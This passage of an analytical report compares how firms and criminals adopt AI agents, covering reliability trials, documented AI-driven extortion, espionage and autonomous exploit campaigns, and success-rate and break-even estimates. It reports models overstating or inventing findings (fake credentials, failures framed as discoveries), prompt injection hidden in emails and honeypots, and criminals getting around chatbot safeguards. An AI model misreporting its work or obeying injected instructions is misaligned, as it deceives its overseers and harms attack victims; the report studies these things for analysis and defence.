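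The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to judge what mattered. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had seen many examples of Epoch's style but still designed a chart too crowded to read easily. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Asking them to check their own work would probably not have fixed much.

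These failures look more like poor judgement than slips. Ten attempts and a perfect checker won't produce a useful experiment if the model lacks the judgement to design one. Epoch also allowed only one attempt per task, so it can't tell whether a model fails sometimes or always. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the quality of the work was the obstacle at Epoch, but weaker evidence that inconsistency was.

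Epoch's standard is also demanding. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on the data centre task in November, so a firm that usually pays contractors for such work might have accepted the output that Epoch rejected. Work that fails the standard can still save time if an employee can fix it faster than they could do it from scratch.

Fable 5.1 did pass one task, a basic charting exercise. Epoch removed it from the trial because the model produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. That success rate was enough, presumably because someone can spot a bad chart at a glance. This small example suggests that an organisation with few other obstacles will adopt an agent soon after it becomes good enough.

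The Remote Labor Index tests quality more widely, using freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with that of a paid professional. In earlier results, given in a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of 240 projects. About 46% of failures were below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or had faulty files. A client can easily spot a missing file but needs some expertise to judge quality. The newest models automate substantially more projects than their predecessors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

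### Integration, liability and habit

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the effects of AI more than how fast its capabilities improve. They expect AI to be transformative, but think institutions will need serious reform to adapt to it. The article announces a new research organisation, and this argument is one of four theses that define the organisation's outlook, so it is better read as a hypothesis about why firms have been slow to use agents than as a finding.

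Kapoor and Narayanan also helped write the Princeton study of agents' reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) notes that they want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind. The two positions fit together, because unreliable agents force organisations to change more. A firm has to decide who checks the agent's work, what the agent may access and who is responsible for its mistakes. Who checks the work would hardly matter if the agent were perfectly reliable.

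The Berkeley interviews come closest to comparing the obstacles directly, because Pan and colleagues list the teams that described each recurring problem. Seven of the 20 teams lacked adequate tests for their agent's work and relied on experts while they built some. Five saw more errors as tasks became more complex. Five, including some of the teams already counted, had to limit what the agent did because of old software and existing security and compliance rules. These numbers are too small to rank the problems, but errors don't stand out as the main one.

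| Obstacle | Evidence from firms or users | Would a more reliable agent remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the work | Five of 20 teams saw more errors on complex tasks; no model met Epoch's standard | Yes |
| Results that are hard to check | Seven of 20 teams lacked adequate tests | Partly, once the firm knows the success rate |
| Old software, security and compliance rules | Five of 20 teams limited the agent's work | Mostly not |
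| Confidential data | 69% of surveyed systems retrieve it | No |
| Habit and trust | Claude Code users approve less as they gain experience | Only gradually |

Liability is hard to separate from reliability as a limit on companies' use of agents. A firm that might have to compensate a customer loses more from each failure, so it needs a more reliable agent. If it decides not to use one, its managers could truthfully cite either legal risk or the agent's errors. But when a rule requires a qualified person to sign a document, the firm needs that person however reliable the agent is.

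Security is more clearly a separate problem. An agent that handles 99.9% of ordinary emails correctly may still obey an instruction an attacker has hidden in one, and the attacker can keep trying until it does. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed nevertheless prioritized the quality of the work. They got much of their security from the same restrictions that limited errors, such as letting an agent read data but not change it. Such restrictions are easier to maintain for an internal assistant than for an agent that has to send money.

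There is good evidence that errors affect how firms use agents once they have them. Teams shorten runs, pay for reviews and keep agents away from irreversible actions, and the Epoch trial shows that poor work can stop automation even where staff have solved the problem of access. The evidence that errors explain why most firms have no agents is much weaker. Nobody has published a good comparison of firms that considered an agent and turned it down, and the internal time horizons come from OpenAI and Google, which face far fewer obstacles than most companies.

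Habit may also be more rational than it looks, since a firm has to estimate an agent's success rate from the jobs it observes. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a firm has to watch it complete about 300 jobs in a row without a failure. A business that processes 20 invoices a week would need 15 weeks, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The new model could well be better on average and still fail on invoices the old one handled correctly. One team in the Berkeley study kept older models running alongside newer ones because updates could break a workflow that already worked.

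## What criminals have done with agents

Criminals have no compliance department to satisfy and can often afford to fail, so one might expect them to hand work to agents sooner than companies do. It is harder to establish what they have actually done, because most of the evidence comes from AI developers, security firms and government agencies, and each sees only part of it. The known cases involve three levels of autonomy:

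- An adviser answers questions or writes text and code, and a person does everything else.
- A directed agent acts with tools, but a person sets its tasks and follows the results.
- A mostly autonomous agent carries out most of an operation, and a person makes only a few decisions, such as which targets to attack.

Criminals who use agents in attacks mainly want money, while state groups usually want information. Security researchers use the same tools to find weaknesses so that somebody can fix them.

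### Decoy servers and underground forums

In 2024 Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up decoy servers to find out whether AI agents were already attacking computers on the internet. The servers looked like easy targets and contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. According to *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), the servers recorded about 8.1 million hacking attempts in roughly three months and detected eight possible AI agents.

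That is about one per million attempts, and some of the eight may have been researchers' experiments. This suggests that agents played almost no part in indiscriminate attacks at the time. But the decoys couldn't detect someone who used a chatbot to write an ordinary attack program, or an agent aimed at a particular victim.

Early studies of underground forums found little enthusiasm for AI either. For *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (2023), the security company Sophos examined four forums and found only about 100 posts about AI on two of them, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency over the same period. Many users doubted that the criminal chatbots on sale were any good, and some suspected they were scams. When Sophos looked again in January 2025, much of the scepticism remained. Sophos sells protection against cybercrime and has little reason to play down a threat, so its findings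 are fairly credible. But forums show only what people will discuss in front of strangers, and both studies came before the attack tools of 2026.

Until early 2026, Google's threat reports mostly described attackers using AI for advice. In November 2025 Google reported the first malware that called a language model while running, but described this as "still nascent". The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware, and that some underground AI services overstated what they offered.

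By September 2026 Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thought it safe to assume that all attackers used AI "in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. His claim may well be true, but it covers even attackers who only use a chatbot to correct their spelling.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude Code

The first well-documented crime committed with an agent took place in the summer of 2025. Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money from its owners. The attacks affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025).

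Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted by OODA Loop. This seems to mean that Claude took part in every stage, since a person still directed the operation. Klein added that one person could now do what might previously have taken a team. The count of 17 victims is not enough to calculate a success rate or an income without the number of failed attacks or paid ransoms.

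In September 2025 Anthropic detected a more autonomous campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The model did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, which is about one in six if a handful means five.

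Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of this checking is easy, such as trying a password. Deciding whether a stolen document is secret or valuable takes longer, and a person may have to read it.

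*Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) describes the model as doing up to 90% of intrusion activity. That share is less informative than it sounds, because the rest included decisions that could determine whether an attack succeeded. Anthropic can see in detail what people do with Claude, but much less of what they do elsewhere. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable and that it catches people who misuse them. Its admission that Claude made things up makes the product look worse, which is some reason to believe it.

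### From dozens of targets to thousands

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery of it may have prevented that, according to *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. AI helped make a tool for an attack that people had planned, and there were no known victims.

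In the second quarter of 2026, a financially motivated attacker went further, breaking into an organisation's cloud account and using agents to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details, all in under six hours. The agents fixed errors as they arose without continuous human input, and the campaign compromised thousands of credentials, as CyberInsider reports from Google's September edition. SecurityBrief Asia describes the same findings as an incremental shift towards less human involvement. A China-linked espionage group that Google was also watching tried to design and build its own agent but got no further than the attempt.

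In late August attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security firm GreyNoise tracked a campaign that began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits. Security researchers had already done the same within a day of disclosure. *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information Age, 2026) adds that models helped to compile lists of targets, but it isn't clear how closely people supervised them.

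On 25 September, a hacker began using agents to attack more than 1,200 websites. Over the next few weeks, the agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the hacker had nothing more to do after starting them. The agents used about $5,000 worth of computing from DeepSeek and Claude models, or roughly $50 per breach.

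About 8% of the attacks succeeded, if each website belonged to a different company. At that rate, the hacker would cover the computing bill if a breach were worth more than $50 on average. The researchers who discovered the campaign counted breaches but didn't measure profits, and the hacker still had to turn access into money. Some criminals don't pay for the computing. Google found that thieves had run AI models on companies' cloud accounts, costing some victims more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

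State groups have used agents on a similar scale. Many recent attacks involve ARTEX, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents to test the security of computer systems. Its developers released it in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes two campaigns in which China-linked groups used it:

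- Microsoft reported that a state-aligned group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems. In several attacks, the group obtained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation.
- CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that another group had targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them.

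Microsoft's figure shows how widely agents can spread their attempts, but it isn't a count of victims.

### What government agencies have seen

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November and traced its malicious use to at least August. On 5 December it extended the warning to similar tools, which it said attackers were using against governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world. The tools automate steps from finding weaknesses to stealing data, but The Hacker News notes that people chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far. The FBI's warning therefore mainly concerns agents that people direct, though some may need little direction.

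The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but did not distinguish attempts from successful break-ins.

A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, a rough measure of how fast the tool spread, reached 8,427 between June and late November. Of these panels, 7,596 first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October. The number of attackers could be much lower than the count, because security researchers and companies' own testers also use the tool, or somewhat higher, because a careful attacker would hide the panel.

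Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with tools like ARTEX, which was reportedly also behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The agents were faster and more thorough than people working without such tools, and cheap to run on many targets at once. The NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave attackers no abilities they couldn't otherwise get.

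The agents also left many traces and were easy to detect. This is probably a bigger drawback for spies, who need to stay hidden, than for most criminals. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

The NCSC doesn't sell security products, but it wants organisations to improve their defences. It published no incident count for the "marked rise". Part of the rise could also come from investigators learning to recognise the traces ARTEX leaves, and so attributing more attacks to agents. Several agencies and companies have independently described the same tools, so the increase is probably real, though outsiders can't measure it.

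### Google's case with no human in the loop

On 16 November Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent. It looked for flaws that new security updates had fixed, wrote exploits for them and attacked websites without human approval. Someone must have set the system up, but nobody had to direct the individual attacks.

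Google did not name a group or a state. Russian comments in the code suggest that the operator spoke Russian, and data on the server suggests that the operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. This evidence does not establish whether the operator was a criminal or worked for a government.

There is stronger evidence that the system acted autonomously than that its attacks succeeded. Google found victims' data on the server but, as Matthews notes, didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The server also held separate scripts for breaking into accounts and exploring networks, and a person could have used some of these to steal the data. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted by Information Age, said the system could reach "an attempted break-in" without a person steering each step, which is a safer claim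 than saying it could complete one.

Two months earlier, Google had said that it hadn't seen end-to-end autonomous attacks on real targets. As CyberInsider reported it, that statement was about finding and exploiting zero-days. But exploit_agent attacked flaws that software makers had already fixed, which is easier because each fix reveals where the flaw was. The November case is an advance on the directed agents Google had described before, but it doesn't show that criminals can automate finding and exploiting zero-days.

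Google's "first" also means the first case that Google identified. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, has described a toolkit called Hephaestus that could run an operation without human action, from choosing a way in to establishing lasting access. Its operators ran several campaigns over a number of months and broke into organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Security testers use similar toolkits legitimately, but these break-ins appear to have been real attacks.

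Google's threat analysts learn about attacks from the intrusions they investigate and from activity on Google's own platforms. They are less likely to hear about an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer and whose victims never ask Google for help. Google also sells AI defences, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes one while announcing that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

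Google also reported many failures. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and were probably written by AI. It's unclear who published them, and some of the publishers may have been researchers or people seeking attention. Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. That count covers all attackers and doesn't show how many of them used AI.

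### Fraud, theft and the operator's skill

Talos examined logs left behind by AI tools, which often record what a person asked for and what the model did, while most accounts of AI-assisted crime describe the results of an attack. The logs probably underrepresent the most skilled criminals, because they come from people careless enough to leave them where researchers could find them. Talos found that even in this group, results depended heavily on how skilled the person already was.

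One operator used AI to build a mass-email system with tens of millions of contact records. The emails were disguised as account updates and went to people who had probably never had an account. The operator's instructions were sometimes as short as "u do it", and the model wrote the software, ran the servers and made the repairs. The emails failed a standard authentication check throughout the period covered by the logs, and Gmail eventually began to limit them. The system also produced implausible statistics, such as all 2,050 emails sent being delivered.

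The operator noticed many of these errors and told the model to find the cause. Much of the model's work was fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused, like the coding agents that spoiled correct solutions by continuing to edit them. The operator knew a lot about email but little about programming, so the model allowed a larger operation but also made it unreliable.

Talos found a Russian-speaking fraudster who was building a chatbot to trick people out of their cryptocurrency. The fraudster instructed it never to reveal that it was an AI. Talos doesn't report any victims, so the case doesn't show that the chatbot could persuade anyone.

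A Spanish-speaking operator had more success with an agent that attacked small applications inside the messaging service Telegram. After giving the agent some guidance, the operator left it to work through a list of targets and report its findings. In at least one case the agent went further and copied an application's records, which covered more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. It also prepared a withdrawal, but Talos doesn't say whether any money moved.

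Financial losses are clearer in an October attack on OpenCode, an AI coding platform. Its founder said that an autonomous model had been attacking the company's systems non-stop for 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money. Forlini reports that some people lost as much as $1,700. The total loss and how much humans helped the model are unknown.

Finding AI on a criminal's computer doesn't prove that an agent committed the crime. Talos found AI sessions throughout the servers of a Turkish-speaking operator who had hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The operation earned money and had 582 machines connected at its peak. But the logs don't link AI to the hijacking or mining software. They show the operator asking for help with server administration and planning a team of AI workers that was apparently never used.

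Legitimate and criminal use can also look alike. One person whom Talos considered a genuine security researcher used AI to document more than 40 possible flaws for a company that pays for such reports. Some of a Brazilian operator's work looked like paid security testing, but at one point the operator had the model try to find working passwords for a website. The model tried about 1.9 million and found none.

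### How often the attacks succeeded

Few sources give both the number of targets and the number of successes. The table lists four cases with enough information to estimate a success rate.

| Case | Who was behind it | Targets | Known successes | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 organisations | A handful of intrusions | Perhaps 1 in 6 |
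| Campaign from 25 September 2026 | Unidentified hacker | Over 1,200 websites | About 100 companies breached | 8% |
| ARTEX campaign, October 2026 | China-based group | Over 200 organisations | Malware at 9 organisations | 4% |
| Theft of login details, described by Talos | French-speaking criminal | 9,180 computers | Data from 54 targets | 0.6% |

The rates can't be used to rank the attackers, because success means something different in each case. One intrusion may give access to a single account and another to a whole network. In the Talos case, the target list and the stolen files may not come from the same run. The operator used AI mainly to build the attack software, so the 0.6% measures that software more than an agent making its own decisions.

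These rates also differ from the task success rates reported for companies' agents. Many of the targets probably had no weakness that the agent could exploit, and even a flawless human attacker would have failed against them. How reliable the agent was therefore depends on how many targets were vulnerable. An agent that breached 8% of all the websites succeeded on 80% of those it could have breached if one in ten was vulnerable, but on only 16% if half were.

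These four cases are also not typical. Investigators are more likely to notice and publicise a campaign that breached 100 companies than one that breached none, so the average attack with agents may be less successful. But an agent that steals data quietly may never appear in anyone's records. A better estimate would require the attackers' own logs from many campaigns, including the failures, and a way to tell which targets were vulnerable.

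## Whether criminal use gives early warning of what agents can do

Criminals can profit from agents that fail most of the time, so they might start using a new ability before companies are willing to. Criminal use would then be a leading indicator, a measure that reliably changes before the thing one wants to predict. Building permits, for example, rise before construction does.

Few people have argued for or against this idea directly. Most writers on AI and crime assume that criminals will take up abilities AI developers have already seen. For example, Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, warned a security conference to expect attackers to deploy groups of agents like those that had hacked outside systems during OpenAI's own tests, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*.

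### What a useful indicator needs

Criminal use would work as a warning only if it rose first, early enough for someone to act, and people heard about it promptly. The FBI's alert about ARTEX came at least ten weeks after attackers started using it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% in ten weeks.

A good indicator also gives few false alarms, which is difficult when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose agents make a sudden advance in one month out of 20. If criminal use jumps in 80% of those months but also in 10% of ordinary months, only about 30% of the jumps will coincide with a real advance.

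How well criminal use meets these requirements depends on whether one wants to predict what the best models can do, how reliably agents finish long tasks, when companies will adopt them, or how much harm attackers will cause. For example, a burst of successful break-ins might be good evidence that attackers will cause more harm next month but no evidence about whether an agent can process 1,000 invoices without a mistake.

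### Why criminals might move first

The break-even model gives a rough idea of how long a head start criminals could have. Assume that an agent's hazard rate is constant, that its time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and that criminals and companies want the same task done. If criminals can profit at a success rate of s₁ and a company needs s₂, the criminals can start earlier by

3.6 × log₂(ln s₁ / ln s₂) months

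In the table, s₁ is 2%, the break-even rate calculated earlier for a user who has no alternative and loses nothing when the agent fails. The company rates also come from the earlier examples.

| How the company uses the agent | Success rate it needs | Criminals' head start |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks each result | 5% | 6 weeks |
| A person checks each result | 30% | 6 months |
| No checks, failures cost £50 | 75% | 14 months |
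| No checks, failures cost £1,000 | 97% | 2 years |

So criminals' head start would be long where companies can tolerate very few mistakes, but very short for work that a program can check, such as much of coding. Procurement and legal review could lengthen it, because they often keep a company from using an agent as soon as it would be profitable. The risk of arrest could shorten it. If that risk meant a criminal needed a 12% success rate, the criminal would be 10 months ahead of the company that needs 75%, instead of 14 months ahead.

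Criminals risk their own money, so a method they keep using is probably profitable, whereas a company may continue a disappointing trial for the sake of appearances. Continued use is weaker evidence when criminals run agents on stolen cloud accounts, as some do, because they aren't paying for the computing.

Agents seem to be encouraging criminals to attempt more. Conor Sherman of the security firm Sysdig told Axios for *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that attackers are now "willing to take shots" at targets they might once have left alone. In an attack called JadePuffer, an agent recovered from an error by rewriting its exploit code in 31 seconds. Companies would also like to know how well agents recover from errors, but a single case doesn't show how often they succeed.

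Criminals can start using agents before companies do because they can profit from a low success rate. For the same reason, their use is a poor guide to reliability. If a campaign needs a 2% success rate to make a profit, a profitable campaign is evidence only that the agent succeeds at least 2% of the time. A company that needs 97% can learn almost nothing from this about whether the agent is reliable enough.

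### Why criminals might follow

Criminals can use only released or stolen models, so the developer usually has a chance to find a new ability before they do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted access because the model was so good at finding security flaws. In July the security firm ThreatDown forecast in *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) that models of this class would probably reach criminal marketplaces within six months, which would be up to nine months after the announcement. ThreatDown sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to exaggerate the threat, but even it expects criminals to get such models later than developers.

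Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far criminals might lag behind the most advanced models if they rely on open-weight ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On short security tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated network attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The network attack comparison is weaker evidence because AISI has only a few of these simulations.

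Criminals don't have to wait for an open-weight model if they can get past the safeguards on a closed one. The extortionist of summer 2025 used Claude Code, a current commercial product. But a University of Edinburgh summary of research on cybercrime communities concludes that the safeguards on the major chatbots significantly reduce harm, although some users have begun to get around them. So if criminals aren't using a model for a task, it may be because the model refuses to help, even though it is capable of the task.

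The same research describes AI's effect on cybercrime as evolution rather than revolution, because most cybercrime already relies on automated tools and ready-made parts. A criminal with a working business has little reason to replace it with an unreliable agent. In the break-even example with W at zero, by contrast, the criminal had no better alternative.

Hilt and McArdle of the security company Trend Micro base a theory of adoption on this caution. They expect criminals to take up a technology quickly only when several conditions hold at once, including diminishing returns from existing methods. The result is a "nexus event", a sudden surge that begins once a leading group has shown that the new method pays. They cite cryptocurrency, which transformed ransomware, as a precedent. They think agents could cause the next surge, since better defences have made ransomware less successful, but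 they believe most criminals are still experimenting with basic AI.

Hilt and McArdle give no dates or adoption figures to test the theory, and Trend Micro sells defences against the surge it predicts. But the two security researchers did illustrate the order of events they describe by demonstrating an ability that they expected criminals to use later. Their prototype sorts the data stolen in ransomware attacks, a job that used to take weeks, and drafts extortion emails from that data.

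If the theory is right, criminal use would stay low for a long time and then jump, even if agents improved steadily. The jump would be a late sign of what agents can do, but it might still give early warning of harm, because other criminals would copy the first successful group.

Both hype and secrecy make this activity hard to measure. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that some criminal AI services are useful but others are public models repackaged at inflated prices, so counting advertisements would produce false alarms. ThreatDown found over 6,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose publishers claimed to have removed the safeguards. Users downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Most of these users may have had no criminal purpose, and nobody can monitor what they do with a model on their own computers.

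### Government tests and the order of events

AISI's tests show most clearly what models could do at a given date. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put models' success rate on apprentice-level security tasks at about 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours.

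According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. By the formula p^n, this would imply a per-step success rate of 96.3%. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which would imply 98.4%. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the rates would probably be lower against a well-defended company.

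AISI also estimates time horizons for security tasks. In February 2026 it found that the leading models' 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with the previous November's estimate of 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

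These tests also have limits. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the best models now pass nearly all of them. AISI also caps the computing for each attempt so that it can compare models over time, so its results understate what an attacker with more money could achieve. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks and found that performance rose with more computing and did not level off.

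The table sets these tests beside the earliest well-documented uses.

| Ability | Laboratory or government test | Legitimate use | Criminal or state use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing jobs with tools under a person's direction | March 2025: METR measures a time horizon of almost an hour | April–November 2025: survey finds agents in production | Summer 2025: extortion with Claude Code |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | April 2026: AISI tests Mythos Preview | By May 2026: defenders report advances with recent models | May 2026: Google reports an exploit probably developed with AI |
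| Breaking into networks with people making key decisions | AISI tests models released from August 2024 on parts of an attack | July 2026: developers release ARTEX for security testing | September 2025: espionage with Claude Code |
| Attacking with almost no human direction | April 2026: Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones | No clear case | September 2026: agents breach about 100 companies |

Laboratory tests came first in at least three of the four rows, by one to five months. Criminals and companies started at about the same time in the first two rows. The dates are rough because a test has a publication date, while a crime may stay hidden for months. Finding an earlier test or crime could change the order.

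The third row is the best evidence that criminal or state use can give early warning of what agents can do. The espionage campaign took place seven months before any model completed The Last Ones unaided. A skilled group got useful work from an agent that couldn't yet finish an attack alone by stepping in at a few important points. An agent can therefore become useful before it can pass a test that requires it to do everything unaided. But the attackers were probably working for a state, and the model's developer was the first to report the campaign. Companies had also been using agents under supervision for months by then.

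### PHP2Shell as a test case

In October 2026 many security experts expected criminals to use AI to attack websites on a huge scale because of PHP2Shell, the two PHP flaws mentioned earlier. About 70% of websites use PHP. Researchers found the underlying bugs in 2024, but PHP's developers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026 the security firm Calif developed working exploits with AI's help, as Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. PHP's maintainers spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October.

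Amazon saw attempts to exploit PHP2Shell four days before the patches came out, according to Riley (2026) in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed.

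GreyNoise had decoy servers that attackers could break into. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts between 21 and 28 October, of which two succeeded, both from the same internet address, or about one success per 105,000 attempts. The total may include attempts on decoys that were not vulnerable, in which case the rate for vulnerable servers alone would be higher. The first success came a week after the fixes, and GreyNoise had confirmed at least six successes by 29 October, according to Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*.

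A much more selective campaign did better. The security firm Dream described an attacker who found about 19,000 exposed firewalls, narrowed them down to 240 in four countries and broke into 24, or 10%. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) puts the number of break-ins at 25. Most of these attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. The attacker had written an exploit for that type of firewall and concentrated on systems linked to the US government. Dream suspects a Chinese group, partly because of the language and tools the attacker used.

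Dream also found Claude Code on the attacker's servers, along with access keys for a tool that used DeepSeek and Kimi models. This suggests that AI helped, but it doesn't show how much of the work an agent did. A breach at a European government body also showed signs of agent use, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

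No mass break-ins had followed by the end of October. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that attackers had compromised firewalls but no site running WordPress, the popular publishing software. More than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

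Criminal use was a poor guide to capability in this case. Researchers using AI had working exploits months before the fixes, while a week after the fixes most attackers still couldn't produce one. Someone who watched only for successful crimes would have underestimated what AI could help a skilled person do. Counting attempts would have led to an overestimate, since millions of them resulted in very few known break-ins.

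The case is less clear as evidence about harm. The flaws were hard to exploit, and Whittaker credits the early fixes with protecting many servers, so the lack of mass break-ins may be due more to good defence than to a lack of ability. Whittaker also suggests that the attackers Amazon saw before 21 October had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. If they found the flaws with AI, some attackers were close behind the researchers, but nobody has established that they did.

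Attackers moved faster on a WordPress flaw disclosed in July than on the PHP flaws. Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre* reports that researchers had found the WordPress flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* reports that working exploit code was public within hours and that attackers immediately began looking for vulnerable sites. Researchers had used AI in both cases, to find the WordPress flaw and to work out how to exploit the PHP ones, so the difference in speed probably had more to do with how easily attackers could get a working exploit than with what the best models could do.

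### When a capability becomes cheap

Criminals' use of a capability may be better evidence that it has become cheap and widely available than that it exists. Martin quotes Britain's NCSC, which attributes attackers' lower costs largely to agent programs like ARTEX combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to commercial models. The NCSC also observed that agents gave attackers no new abilities, which is consistent with lower costs being the main change, since these can lead to many more attacks without any advance in capability.

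AISI's price for a long run at a simulated network attack was about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. If a break-in were worth $1,000 and computing were the only cost, an attacker would break even by succeeding in 8.5% of runs with Opus, but only 0.12% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek didn't get as far in the attack, but it could still be the better choice for a criminal attacking poorly defended targets.

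The dates are also consistent with this explanation. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, GLM-5.2 roughly matched it on short security tasks in June, ARTEX followed in July, and the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. On this timeline, criminals began using the capability widely about seven months after it appeared in a frontier model and three months after it appeared in an open-weight model. However, a single sequence could easily be a coincidence, and some attackers used closed models.

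Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't help much to predict what companies will do. Most teams in the Berkeley study chose proprietary models and cared little about the price of running them. A company that can't check an agent's work still couldn't check it if the agent cost a hundredth as much.

The explanation is more useful for predicting harm, because a cheap attack that works for one group will probably work for others. Attackers were using ARTEX by August and the wider rise began in September, so the first cases may have come a few weeks before the rise. Security firms and AI developers that saw the August attacks could have had an early warning, but the FBI's alert came two months into the rise, too late to give one to people who relied on public reports.

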